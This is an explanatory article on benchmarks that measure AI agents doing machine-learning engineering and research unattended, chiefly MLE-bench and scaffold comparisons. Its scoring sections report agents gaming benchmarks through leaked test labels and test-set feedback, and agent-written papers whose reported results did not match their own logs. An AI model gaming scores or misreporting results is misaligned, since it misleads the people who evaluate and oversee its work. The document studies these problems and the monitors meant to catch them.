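# Benchmarks of machine-learning research and engineering by AI agents working without human help

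## What an unattended run is, and three ways to measure the loss of the human

Machine-learning research consists largely of running experiments on a computer. Someone writes code that trains a model, runs it, looks at the result, changes the code and runs it again. Since 2023 researchers have built benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them) to find out how much of this work an AI agent can do. An agent, in this literature, is a language model that acts in a loop, issuing a command, reading the output and deciding what to do next. A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a program around it that supplies the prompts, tools, memory and loop. This program is called the scaffold, or in many papers the harness.

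Most of these benchmarks test unattended runs, in which no person intervenes between the task prompt and the final submission. An intervention is any human action during the run that changes what the agent does or can do, such as restarting a crashed machine or extending a deadline. Part of the interest in such runs comes from safety. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) warned in *MLE-bench* that agents able to improve their own training code could advance AI much faster than human researchers do, and perhaps faster than people can understand the effects. That warning assumes that agents can work without a human. Few benchmarks measure how much worse the work gets without one, which is a different question from how well agents score.

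### One run from start to finish

MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. Each run starts with about a page of instructions. They give the locations of the data and the competition's description, the time budget (the wall-clock time allowed for one attempt), and the hardware. The instructions require the agent to train a model and forbid it to label the test cases by hand or look at other people's solutions. The agent must also save its predictions to a single file at a fixed path, and the attempt fails if that file is missing.

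The agent works inside a container, a sealed software environment with its own files, on a machine with 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory and one graphics card. It issues commands to list the files, read the description, write a training script and run it, then reads the error message, fixes the script and runs it again. The agent can use a small tool to check whether its prediction file has the right format, but the tool doesn't measure how good the predictions are. The run ends after at most 24 hours. Grading code then compares the file with test answers that the agent never saw, and determines where the score would rank on the leaderboard of the people who entered the original competition.

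Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023) built an early form of this set-up, *MLAgentBench*. It had 13 tasks, each with an automatic evaluator, and a run counted as a success if the agent improved on the starter code by at least 10%. For simplicity, they framed it in terms of automation, but they noted that a researcher could step in during a run and edit the agent's files or plans.

### The operator's five jobs

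A human operator working alongside the agent would have five jobs: choosing the next step, removing obstacles, checking results, deciding when to stop, and picking the final answer. These jobs still have to be done in an unattended run, so either the scaffold's author sets a rule for them in advance or the prompt assigns them to the model.

Scaffolds can differ widely in how much they let the model choose its next step. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe a scaffold that leaves very little of that choice to the model. AIDE keeps every script the model has written in a tree, along with its score, and a hard-coded policy picks what happens next. If there are still too few first drafts, the model writes another. If a script has crashed and some of its debugging allowance remains, the model gets the error log and attempts a repair. Otherwise the model makes exactly one change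 to a working script, usually the best one, so that the score shows the effect of that change. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, instead gave the model a single session that filled the whole time budget and let it decide what to try.

Blockages are harder to write rules for, because a rule covers only the failures its author foresaw. Chan and colleagues added waiting and automatic retries when the model's provider refused a request. They also cut off file listings that would have overfilled the model's context window. Agents still ran commands that overloaded the machine's disk or memory, which killed the process and ended the run early. An operator would probably have noticed and restarted the run.

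The usual substitute for a person checking the results is a validation score, which the agent gets by setting aside part of the training data and testing its model on that part. AIDE uses this score to guide its whole search. The score will expose a weak model, but if the agent has split the data carelessly, it can be excellent yet meaningless, and no person is there to question it. Other checks are only instructions. In *MLR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended research tasks, the prompt forbids the agent to "use synthetic results or generate any fake data". This instruction doesn't verify that the experiment took place, which an operator could do by reading the log.

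Two of the three scaffolds that Chan and colleagues tried tended to stop early, with time left and the task unfinished. Some runs lasted only minutes, although the prompt told the agent to keep improving its score for the full 24 hours. The researchers reworded the description of one scaffold's "final answer" tool so that the agent would use it only after exhausting every other idea. AIDE avoids the problem because its own code controls the loop, which continues until the time or a preset number of attempts runs out. Brilliantov and colleagues prompt the model to carry on whenever it ends its turn.

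An unattended agent must also choose its final answer. A long run produces many candidate solutions, and AIDE returns the one with the highest validation score. Brilliantov and colleagues call this self-selection and compare it with oracle selection, which picks the candidate with the best hidden test score. Oracle selection can't be used in practice because it needs the answers, but it provides an upper bound. The difference between the two, the selection gap, is what the agent loses by choosing badly among solutions it already has. This loss can be visible within a run. When Chan and colleagues graded AIDE's current best attempt every hour, the number of competitions with a medal-worthy answer sometimes fell because AIDE's method of picking the best attempt was imperfect.

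### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

One way to measure what agents lack is to compare them with human experts on the same task. The score people reach is called the human baseline, and it means little without the conditions they worked under. RE-Bench compares experts and agents under matched time budgets. The people on a Kaggle leaderboard often had weeks or months while the agent had a day, but the agent could use methods that did not exist when they competed.

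A second comparison keeps the agent the same and varies how much people have prepared for it, such as by writing a scaffold for this kind of task, providing starter code, or summarizing the data in the prompt. This also measures the effect of human work, but the work is done before anyone knows where the run will get stuck. AIDE's rules, for example, set down in advance decisions that an operator would otherwise make during the run.

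Another comparison directly measures the effect of removing the human. It holds the model, scaffold, task and time budget fixed and changes only whether a person can intervene during the run.

An invented example shows how far the answers can differ. Suppose a task is scored from 0 to 100, and an agent with a plain scaffold reaches 40 on its own.

| Compared with (all figures invented) | Score | Apparent "drop" |
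|---|---|---|
| A human expert with the same time budget | 70 | 30 |
| The same agent, with a scaffold written for this kind of task | 55 | 15 |
| The same agent and plain scaffold, with a person who can intervene | 48 | 8 |

Only the 8 points measure the loss from leaving the agent alone, though any of the three figures could be reported that way. The 30-point gap also includes everything the expert can do that the agent could not have done even with help. The three figures can also move in different directions. A stronger agent might score 75 alone, 5 points above the expert, and 90 with an operator who spots a bug in the second hour, so it would still lose 15 points by working alone. The loss can also be negative, if the operator's advice is worse than what the agent would have done without it.

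Jiang and colleagues, most of them at the company that makes AIDE, compared AIDE with a person directing ChatGPT on 16 Kaggle tasks with tabular data. Both used the model GPT-4 Turbo. AIDE outscored 51% of human competitors on average, and the person directing ChatGPT outscored 41%. The person worked without AIDE's tree search, so the ten-point difference can't be attributed specifically to the removal of the human or to the change in scaffold.

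To measure the loss properly, a benchmark needs an assisted arm, which is a second set of runs identical to the first except that a person is available. Most benchmarks have none, and measuring the unattended scores more carefully can't make up for that. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) surveyed evaluations in data science, a neighbouring field. Most of them tested either assistants that follow a human's steps or fully autonomous agents, with little in between, and several of the exceptions used simulated users instead of people. The time required is presumably one reason. A single pass through MLE-bench takes 75 runs of 24 hours, or 1,800 hours, which is roughly a working year for a person who sat through all of it. Different operators would also help in different ways, which would make the test harder for other laboratories to repeat.

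A careful record of human interventions doesn't show how much they affected the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and documented every human intervention in runs that were meant to be autonomous. The researchers intervened three times, to patch a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by 24 hours, and ask for a more readable rewrite of the finished papers. The effect of this help can't be measured without matching runs in which they withheld it.

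### Scoring, gaming and contamination

All three comparisons subtract one score from another, so any flaw in the scoring affects them too. MLE-bench and PostTrainBench, in which agents train small language models, both use a hidden test metric. This kind of scoring takes little effort and is repeatable, but as Kirgis and colleagues point out, it restricts a benchmark to tasks whose success can be defined by a metric in advance. CORE-Bench uses exact answers: the agent reruns a published study's code, and the figures it reports are either right or wrong. PaperBench asks the agent to rebuild a published paper's experiments from scratch, which no single number can measure. It therefore uses a rubric, a weighted list of requirements, which an LLM judge (a language model that grades in place of a person) applies to the submission. Open-ended research may need expert review. Kirgis and colleagues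 had the researchers who wrote the unpublished papers grade the agents' work, but this took so much effort that it covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the work.

An LLM judge's assessment is limited by the material it sees. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer-science papers and scored them twice on a ten-point scale, first with an automatic reviewer that read only the manuscript and then with reviewers that could also open the code and logs. Each agent's average score was between 0.4 and 0.9 points lower in the second round, though some of that drop may come from the change of reviewers. The researchers' own inspection provides stronger evidence. They found that the reported results did not match the files the agent had left behind in 5% of the papers by Codex and 77% of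 those by Kimi Code.

Gaming the scoring, or reward hacking, means raising the measured score by a route that the task's designers did not intend or had forbidden. In MLE-bench, an agent could do this by submitting test answers it remembers from training or by copying a winner's code. To detect this, Chan and colleagues use a language model that checks the agents' logs for violations, and software that compares each submission with 50 public solutions to the same competition. Sometimes the benchmark itself exposes the answers. Brilliantov and colleagues describe an MLE-bench task in which the agent must outline structures in images of kidney tissue, but the preparation script had copied the correct outlines into the agent's test folder. If an agent opens those files, its score is worthless, whether or not this counts as cheating. Kirgis and colleagues used a narrower definition and looked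 for hidden or misrepresented experiments and data, so a finding of no significant reward hacking in their study does not conflict with frequent gaming in another.

Gaming the score can make the measured loss of the human smaller than the real one. An operator who checks results would catch some of the gaming and throw those results out. Without an operator, those results count, so an agent can score as well as it would under supervision, or better, even though its work is worse.

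Contamination means that the task or its solution was in the model's training data. Kaggle competitions are likely to be affected because winners often explain their methods in public, and Chan and colleagues found early on that GPT-4's base model could continue several rows of a well-known Kaggle dataset from memory. To test whether contamination raised scores, they measured a model's familiarity with each competition by the probability it assigned to the text of the competition's pages, and checked whether it scored higher on familiar competitions. They also rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognise. Neither test showed inflated scores for GPT-4o, the model they examined, but they did not guarantee the same for later models. Contamination distorts a comparison most when the agent is measured against a human expert who had never seen the answer. When the same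 model is tested with and without an operator, it has the same training data in both conditions, so part of the effect should cancel, though an agent that already remembers a solution also has less use for help. Unpublished research questions, like those Kirgis and colleagues used, avoid the problem because there is no published solution to remember.

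## MLE-bench: Kaggle competitions entered by agents alone

MLE-bench has become the standard test of how well AI agents do machine-learning engineering without human help. In October 2024, the best agent that Chan and colleagues tried won a medal in about one in six competitions. By 2026, several teams were reporting medals in about seven in ten. The agents have clearly improved, but the difference between the two figures probably overstates their progress, because the later teams used faster hardware, some of their agents could search the web, and a few of the competitions leak their own answers.

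### Turning a finished competition into a test

Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions. They excluded those that Kaggle vets less strictly and screened the remaining 586 by hand. To qualify, a competition had to require modern machine-learning skills, have a description complete enough to work from, and use a metric they could compute on their own machines. The final 75 range from identifying whale calls in audio recordings to finding ink in ancient scrolls, and their original organisers awarded almost $2 million in prizes. The team also rated each competition's complexity by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. They rated 22 as low (under two hours), 38 as medium (two to ten hours) and 15 as high (more than ten hours).

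MLE-bench's competitions are harder than the Kaggle tasks on which AIDE's developers had reported beating about half of human competitors. The models available when AIDE came out would have beaten the median competitor on MLE-bench only about 10% of the time. The competitions are still easier than most research, because someone has already stated the problem, cleaned the data and chosen the metric. Chan and colleagues point out that in real AI research, people often have to work out the dataset and metric themselves.

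Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition ends. For those competitions, the team made a new test set from the public training data, usually by setting aside 10% of it. The agent therefore has somewhat less training data than the original competitors had and is tested on different cases. To check that scores remained comparable, the team confirmed that each competition's sample submission scored about the same on the original and new test sets. Some of the new test sets are very small. The scroll competition came with three training samples, and one became the test set, which leaves the agent two to learn from.

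Each Kaggle competition has two leaderboards. The public one shows entrants' scores while the competition is open, and they can often submit up to five times a day. The private one decides the final ranking. MLE-bench uses the private leaderboard because some entrants tune their work too closely to the public one. It gives the agent the medal its score would have won there. Medal thresholds depend on the number of teams. Bronze or better goes to the top 40% when fewer than 250 teams entered, to the top 100 teams when between 250 and 999 entered, and to the top 10% in larger competitions. With 2,000 teams, 200th place earns bronze and roughly 14th place earns gold.

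The headline score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. Chan and colleagues found only nine people who had ever won medals in 75 different competitions. Those people had years to do it, and they could check how good their predictions were on the public leaderboard several times a day. The agent can query a validation server without limit, but the server checks only the file's format.

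Medals are also a coarse measure. *MLE-World* (2026), which compares agents on 17 tasks, cites a competition to spot cacti in aerial photographs in which 150 human teams share a perfect score of 1.0. An agent that scores 0.99996 beats 87.7% of the leaderboard but gets no medal. Which of two agents ranks higher can depend on the measure. In the paper's comparison, one agent won gold twice as often as another (11.8% against 5.9% of attempts) but produced fewer valid files and ranked about ten percentile points lower on average.

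### The 2024 results and where the runs stalled

Each agent had one Nvidia A10 graphics card (GPU) with 24 GB of memory. Chan and colleagues ran most agents through the full set of competitions three times. They ran o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, 16 times, and GPT-4o with AIDE 36 times. OpenHands and MLAB are general-purpose scaffolds, but AIDE's makers built it for Kaggle competitions.

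| Model | Scaffold | Valid submission | Above human median | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | AIDE | 82.8% | 29.4% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | AIDE | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AIDE | 51.1% | 12.9% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | OpenHands | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | AIDE | 27.3% | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | MLAB | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

Many attempts produced no valid submission to score. GPT-4o with AIDE delivered no file in 29% of its attempts and an invalid one in another 16%. Agents could have detected the invalid files with the validation server, but the transcripts show that they didn't always use it, even though the prompts encouraged them to.

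These failures explain a good part of the difference between the two OpenAI models. Among attempts with a valid file, GPT-4o won a medal about 16% of the time and o1-preview about 20%. If GPT-4o had produced valid files as often as o1-preview and still won medals with about 16% of them, its overall medal rate would have been about 13%, roughly halfway to o1-preview's. This estimate is somewhat high, because agents probably fail to produce valid files more often in the harder competitions.

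Other runs stalled because the agents planned badly around time and hardware. All three scaffolds repeatedly gave the model the time remaining, yet the agents rarely mentioned how long their code would take to run. Overloaded disks and memory ended some runs, and MLAB often filled its context window by opening files thousands of lines long. Of the three scaffolds, MLAB and OpenHands tended to stop early.

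In a test with different hardware, GPT-4o with AIDE adapted little to its resources. It won medals in 9.1% of attempts with no GPU, 8.7% with the standard single GPU and 10.2% with two. These figures have an uncertainty of up to two points, so they are practically the same. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the runs with two GPUs and found no attempt to use the second. A human engineer would probably have trained larger models on the better machine, or at least run two experiments at once.

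The medals came mostly from the easier competitions. o1-preview won a medal in 34.3% of its attempts at low-complexity competitions, 8.8% at medium and 10.0% at high. In 16 passes through the benchmark, it never won a medal for object detection or image segmentation (outlining objects in a picture). Chan and colleagues concluded that the agents do well when a well-known approach is enough but struggle to debug their code and recover from mistakes. Those are the points where a human operator would be most likely to step in.

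### More time and more attempts

To test whether more time helps, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o with AIDE 100 hours per competition instead of 24 and raised the limit on candidate solutions from 500 to 5,000. The medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. The agent won a large share of its medals in the first couple of hours. After that, the total rose slowly, apart from dips caused by how AIDE picks its best attempt.

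The alternative is to start again from scratch several times. The usual measure for this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose an agent has made n runs at a competition and c of them won a medal. Then

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{competitions}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The denominator counts the ways to draw k runs from the n available, and the numerator counts the draws in which no run won a medal. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random draw contains no medal, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one. The symbol in front denotes the average over all the competitions.

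If an agent won a competition in 2 of 16 runs, the formula gives 1 − 14/16, or 12.5%, for a single attempt. For eight attempts, there are 12,870 ways to draw eight runs from sixteen, and 3,003 of them include neither winning run, so pass@8 is 1 − 3,003/12,870, or about 77%. A simpler method is to treat 12.5% as the true chance of success and compute 1 − 0.875⁸, which gives only 66%. With few runs, the simpler method gives answers that are too low on average, so researchers use the longer formula.

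o1-preview's average medal rate over all 75 competitions doubled from 16.9% at pass@1 to 34.1% at pass@8, a much smaller rise than in the example. If the agent had had the same 16.9% chance in every competition, eight attempts would have won medals in more than three-quarters of them. The actual figure is much lower because the agent won medals repeatedly in some competitions, while in most competitions eight attempts did no better than one.

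GPT-4o also roughly doubled its score, to 17.0%, with six attempts. Those attempts take 144 hours in total, while the single 100-hour run reached only 11.8%. Starting over looks more effective than continuing, perhaps because a new attempt isn't tied to an early mistake.

However, achieving the pass@k score in practice requires recognising the winning attempt. The grading code can do this because it has the hidden answers, but an agent working alone has to choose one file to submit without them. If it chooses by validation score, it will sometimes choose a losing attempt and lose part of the gain from 16.9% to 34.1%. An operator could recover some of this by reading the eight solutions and rejecting any with a suspicious validation score. But the operator doesn't have the hidden answers either, so pass@8 is an upper limit for choosing among the eight files, with or without a person.

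### Checks for cheating and memorised solutions

Chan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to look for rule-breaking in the logs and code of every medal-winning attempt. It checked whether the agent had written the predictions by hand, called on another language model for help, or tried to access data or code without permission. It flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning attempts for writing predictions by hand, and 11.8% of Llama's for trying to access unauthorised material. People reviewed the flagged attempts and found that all of them were false alarms. People are therefore still needed to check results after a run, even if they take no part in the run itself. Missed violations are harder to count than false alarms, because someone would also have to read the logs that the checker passed.

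The plagiarism detector, Dolos, converts the agent's code to a form that ignores variable names, then looks for sequences of 23 code elements that match the public solutions. Submissions with more than 60% similarity are disqualified and reviewed further. No medal-winning submission exceeded that threshold. Dolos can catch copied code, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to detect an agent that remembers a winner's strategy, such as which model to fine-tune, and then writes the code itself.

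The rewritten competition descriptions were meant to expose this kind of memory. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. The uncertainties were 1.0 and 0.6 percentage points respectively, so a true drop of about two points, almost a quarter of the score, would have been hard to detect.

The rewritten descriptions also kept some clues to the original competitions. Chan and colleagues print one example, from a competition about the magnetic interaction between atoms. The new description drops the title and background but keeps the names of the data files and the unusual column name "scalar_coupling_constant", presumably because the agent needs them to navigate the data. A model trained on text about this competition could still recognise it. The training data of later models may also contain more about the 75 competitions, because several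 teams have since published their agents' code or complete records of their runs on them.

### Medal rates in 2026

Chan and colleagues keep a public leaderboard on the benchmark's code page. In February 2026 the top entry was Disarray, which combines four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and won medals in 77.8% of attempts. Both Disarray and the second-placed LoongFlow, at 62.7%, are marked for "known leakage". For entries since late April 2025, the mark means that the makers themselves reported that their agent uses leaked test labels, so an entry without it has not necessarily passed an inspection. Only three of the top ten entries had public source code for outsiders to check.

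Some of the leaks come from the benchmark. The code page lists known problems with eleven of the 75 competitions, and in four of them the data reveal the answers. In a gesture-recognition task, the test files contain the correct labels. In a competition to predict which requests for a free pizza succeed, one column holds the name of the person who gave the pizza, if there was one. An agent could exploit that column unintentionally by training a model on all the data it has. Chan and colleagues have postponed the repairs to a second version of the benchmark to avoid invalidating existing entries, and until then new entries must include the faulty competitions. The four leaks can raise an agent's medal rate by up to 5.3 percentage points.

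A more serious problem is test-set feedback, in which a scaffold runs the grading code during the search and uses the hidden score to decide what to try next. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) follows the official leaderboard in excluding submissions that used such feedback, and its comparison includes neither Disarray nor LoongFlow. Disarray won medals in 71.1% of its attempts at the high-complexity competitions, while no unmarked entry in the February table exceeded 42.2%. Only one of those 15 competitions is among the four known leaks, so the leaks can't explain the lead. Test-set feedback or the combination of four models could explain it, but outsiders can't tell which without the source code.

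Pro² Agent, which Chen and colleagues developed at Google and Johns Hopkins University, has the highest medal rate among the systems without a reported leak. It won medals in 76.0% of the competitions when given 48 hours for each and in 70.7% when given the standard 24. Within 24 hours, AIBuildAI-2 also reached 70.7%, and the agent in *ScienceFlow* (2026) reached 70.2%. Chen and colleagues took other teams' figures from those teams' papers or from the leaderboard.

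| System | Main model | GPU | Hours | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE (2024) | o1-preview | one A10 | 24 | 16.9% |
| MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | two H100s | 24 | 62.7% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | one H200 | 12 | 65.3% |
| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview | up to two | 24 | 70.2% |
| AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | one A100 | 24 | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | one A100 | 24 | 70.7% |
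| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | one A100 | 48 | 76.0% |
| Disarray (known leakage) | four models combined | not listed | 24 | 77.8% |

Every recent system whose GPU is listed in the table ran on a more powerful one than the A10 used in 2024. Extra hardware made no difference to GPT-4o, but an agent that plans around its resources could benefit from it. Pro² Agent also searches the web for suitable methods within its time budget. MLE-bench allows internet access if developers disclose it, but forbids agents to look at solutions to the competition, which Kaggle winners often publish. Preparation differs too. In *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026), ML-Master 2.0 built up experience on 407 other Kaggle competitions before it reached 56.4% on the benchmark. Brilliantov and colleagues observe that published results almost never share the same model and hardware, so it is hard to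 attribute a gain to the scaffold.

The gaps near the top are small enough for luck to matter. Chen and colleagues ran Pro² Agent once at each time budget, and it won 53 medals in 24 hours and 57 in 48 hours. They interpret the difference as a sign that the agent keeps winning more medals when it has more time. But ML-Master 2.0's three runs had a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which implies that single runs typically land about four points, or three competitions, away from their average. MLEvolve's runs on the February leaderboard varied about half as much. Pro² Agent's four extra medals could be a real gain from the second day, but one run at each budget can't establish that. *Praxist* (2026) also reports a single run of each agent on all 75 competitions, and it doesn't compare its results with the public leaderboard because the entries there follow different conventions and average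 several runs.

Repeated attempts seem to add much less than they did in 2024. In *ScienceFlow*, at least one of the three runs won a medal in 54 of the 75 competitions (72.0%). If the 70.2% average that Chen and colleagues list comes from the same three runs, the second and third attempts added only one or two competitions. In that case, the agent succeeded and failed in nearly the same competitions each time, and a person choosing the best of its three runs would have gained very little. Choosing among the many candidates within one run is a separate problem, and the selection gap remains there.

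The broken and missing submission files seen in 2024 have largely disappeared. Pro² Agent produced a valid submission for all 75 competitions in both runs. Its scaffold gives several of the operator's jobs to other models and to fixed rules. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, sets the goals and checks the working model's progress every ten steps. A reviewer model has to approve the code before a full experiment starts, a short trial run measures how much memory the code needs, and a monitor stops training that has stalled or gone wrong. These checks may well help, but MARS+ and MLEvolve also reached 100% valid submissions with different designs, so better models are probably part of the reason. Pro² Agent's valid submissions still failed to beat the human median in 12 of the 75 competitions, even with 48 hours for each.

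## How much the program around the model matters

In experiments published in October 2026, Brilliantov and colleagues at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL kept the model, hardware and time budget fixed and changed only the scaffold. Letting the model run its own code improved the results a lot. Almost nothing the researchers added after that helped, and some additions made the results much worse.

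Every agent had one A100 graphics card, 12 processor cores and 144 GB of memory. Unless stated otherwise, the model was GLM 5.2, which the researchers ran on their own servers. They used 29 or 30 of the 75 competitions, and 14 of the harder ones for some tests. These scores can't be compared with scores on the full benchmark, because almost a third of its competitions are of low complexity, compared with five of the 30 used here. Even within the study, the same agent won medals in 59.4% of attempts on the 29 competitions and 55.7% on the 14.

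Besides medals, Brilliantov and colleagues report the percentile, meaning the share of human leaderboard entries that the agent beat. The ranges in brackets below are 95% confidence intervals. If the interval for a difference includes zero, we can't tell from the data which scaffold is better. The intervals reflect how much repeated runs vary (three or four per competition for the 24-hour runs), but not how the results might change with other competitions.

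### From writing scripts to running them

In the simplest set-up, the model can only write scripts. The scaffold gives it the competition's description and a summary of the data, with column statistics and the first few rows. The model replies with a complete script, which the scaffold runs. If the script crashes, the model gets the error message and must write a corrected version. The model never opens the data itself and can't test part of an idea before submitting a complete script.

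The next set-up gives the model a coding-agent environment where it can read and edit files and run commands. The model inspects the data, tries its design in trial runs that use little compute, and then makes one full training run. Both set-ups have a six-hour limit and must produce one file of predictions.

This change had the largest effect in the study. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, the two strongest models, improved sharply. With access to the machine, GLM 5.2 won a medal in 36.8% of attempts (35.5 to 38.2). Gemma 4, a much smaller model, also improved. The preview versions of DeepSeek V4 gained almost nothing, but the final versions gained clearly. Brilliantov and colleagues hypothesize that the final versions had received more training as coding agents, which would mean that access to a computer helps only a model that has learned to use one. But the versions may also differ in other ways.

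The same comparison provides some evidence about contamination. A model reproducing a memorized solution should do nearly as well without access to the machine, and these models didn't. They could still have memorized which methods won a competition and used the machine to get those methods working.

### Four rules for choosing the next attempt

A six-hour attempt leaves most of a 24-hour budget unused, so the researchers chained attempts together. Each new attempt could start from an earlier solution and the notes that came with it, and the model decided whether to refine that solution or try something else. They compared four rules for choosing the starting point:

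- Chain always continues from the most recent solution.
- Greedy continues from the solution with the best validation score.
- UCB1 balances a solution's score against how often the agent has already built on it.
- Best-of-N starts from nothing every time and submits the attempt with the best validation score.

UCB1 comes from the theory of gambling on several slot machines with unknown payouts, where a player must divide the money between the best machine so far and machines that might be better. For each solution *n*, the scaffold computes

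$$R(n)=\frac{\text{rank}(n)}{V-1}+0.75\sqrt{\frac{\ln(V+1)}{C(n)+1}}$$

and continues from the solution with the highest value. *V* is the number of solutions so far, and *C(n)* is the number of attempts that started directly from *n*. The rank runs from 0 for the worst score to *V* − 1 for the best, and a solution gets credit for the best score among its descendants. Suppose there are five solutions. The best has already been the starting point for three attempts, so its value is 1 + 0.50 = 1.50. The second-best has not been used yet and gets 0.75 + 1.00 = 1.75, so the agent builds on that one next.

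No two search rules differed significantly in percentile or medal rate. The largest gap was UCB1's lead of 2.71 percentile points over best-of-N (−1.44 to 6.60). The intervals are wide enough that one rule could still have a real advantage of several points, but the experiment rules out a large effect.

### One long session

Brilliantov and colleagues then removed the search rule. Their agent, Malena, is the single session mentioned earlier, which lasts the full 24 hours and in which the model chooses what to try. The model can register any number of submissions, and each prompt to continue includes the time remaining. Malena also has tools for recording submissions, checking the time and hardware, and running jobs in the background.

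Malena's medal rate was higher than every search rule's, by 6.6 percentage points over UCB1 (interval 0.4 to 12.9) and 11.9 over best-of-N (5.6 to 18.6). Its leads over UCB1 and greedy are less certain than its lead over best-of-N, because their intervals barely exclude zero and Malena's percentile was not significantly different from theirs.

Small changes to Malena could lower its medal rate substantially. When the scaffold sent automatic messages about elapsed time at four fixed points, the rate fell from 59.4% to 48.9%, which the researchers tentatively attribute to distraction. Removing the tool for checking time and hardware, along with the background-job tools, lowered it to 50.6%. Removing only the job tools did not lower it, so the loss probably came from the missing time and hardware information. The agent seems to need a way to check the time, but not automatic reminders. A human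 operator's messages would also interrupt the agent, so the advice in them would have to be good enough to make up for the interruption.

### The cost of choosing the final answer

Much of Malena's advantage over best-of-N comes from a smaller selection gap, the loss from submitting something other than the best solution found.

| Scaffold (29 competitions, 24 hours) | Percentile, self-selected | Percentile, oracle-selected | Selection gap |
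|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 (0.8 to 3.2) |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 (2.5 to 5.4) |
| Greedy | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 (1.0 to 5.1) |
| Chain | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 (1.4 to 2.9) |
| Best-of-N | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 (4.3 to 9.6) |

Best-of-N and Malena found almost equally good solutions, scoring 71.0 and 71.2 when an oracle selected the best one. Best-of-N finished five points below Malena because it picked the wrong solution more often. Chain chose fairly well, but its best solutions were worse.

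Brilliantov and colleagues suspect that best-of-N chooses badly because its validation scores aren't comparable. Each independent attempt sets aside its own part of the training data for validation. If one attempt happens to pick easy cases and its model scores 0.93, that model will be chosen over a better one that scored 0.91 on hard cases. Malena usually keeps the same validation data throughout the session, so its scores can be compared. The researchers haven't tested this explanation directly.

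This is a drawback of having nobody to pick the final answer. An operator who noticed the mismatch could test all the candidates on the same data before choosing. That wouldn't close the whole gap, because some of the error is noise.

The researchers also tried to shrink the gap automatically, starting from 5.4 points for best-of-N with a 12-hour budget. Giving every attempt the same simple starting solution, with its validation method already in place, cut the gap to 2.0. But it made the best solutions worse, so the self-selected score fell from 62.6 to 61.2. Strict written instructions about validation cut the gap to 3.8 and raised the score to 63.7, though that increase could be due to chance. A validation set with hidden answers cut the gap to 4.5, but it would be hard to use in practice because it relied on the benchmark's own code for splitting the data, which a person would have to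 supply for a new task.

Choosing the wrong final answer hurt earlier agents even more. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) found that picking the final answer by its hidden test score would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 points. Several of the same researchers later addressed this in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), with a scaffold that divides the labelled data at random before the run. The agent trains on 80%, the search uses scores from another 10%, and the scaffold makes the final choice on the last 10%, which neither the agent nor the search has used. They report that scores then keep improving with more computing time, and conclude that the apparent overfitting in earlier work came from noisy evaluation. The method leaves a fifth of the labelled data out of training, which may be why a similar measure did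 not help Brilliantov and colleagues.

### Delegation, parallel copies and messages

Many recent scaffolds divide the work among several agents. Brilliantov and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on the 14 harder competitions. In the first, the prompt encouraged Malena to delegate parts of the work to subordinate agents. In the second, three Malena sessions ran in parallel on the same machine, independently of one another. In the third, the three sessions could also send each other messages.

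| Scaffold (14 competitions, 24 hours) | Any medal, self-selected | Any medal, oracle-selected |
|---|---|---|
| One Malena session | 55.7% (48.2 to 62.9) | 60.4% |
| With delegation | 45.2% (38.1 to 54.8) | 47.0% |
| Three parallel copies | 52.4% (42.8 to 61.9) | 60.7% |
| Three copies with messages | 33.3% (23.8 to 40.5) | 53.0% |

Compared competition by competition, the loss from delegation was 10.5 points, but the interval runs from a gain of 1.0 to a loss of 22.0. The loss from parallel copies that exchanged messages was 22.4 points (10.8 to 33.7), which is unlikely to be chance. Most of this loss came from how the copies chose their final answer. The three copies produced a medal-winning answer in 53.0% of attempts but submitted one in only 33.3%.

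The copies had to share one graphics card, so each had less computing power than a single session running alone. That makes the comparison fair for someone with fixed hardware, but it doesn't show how well three agents would cooperate on three machines. The researchers also tested only simple forms of coordination and left more elaborate ones to later work.

### Against four published scaffolds

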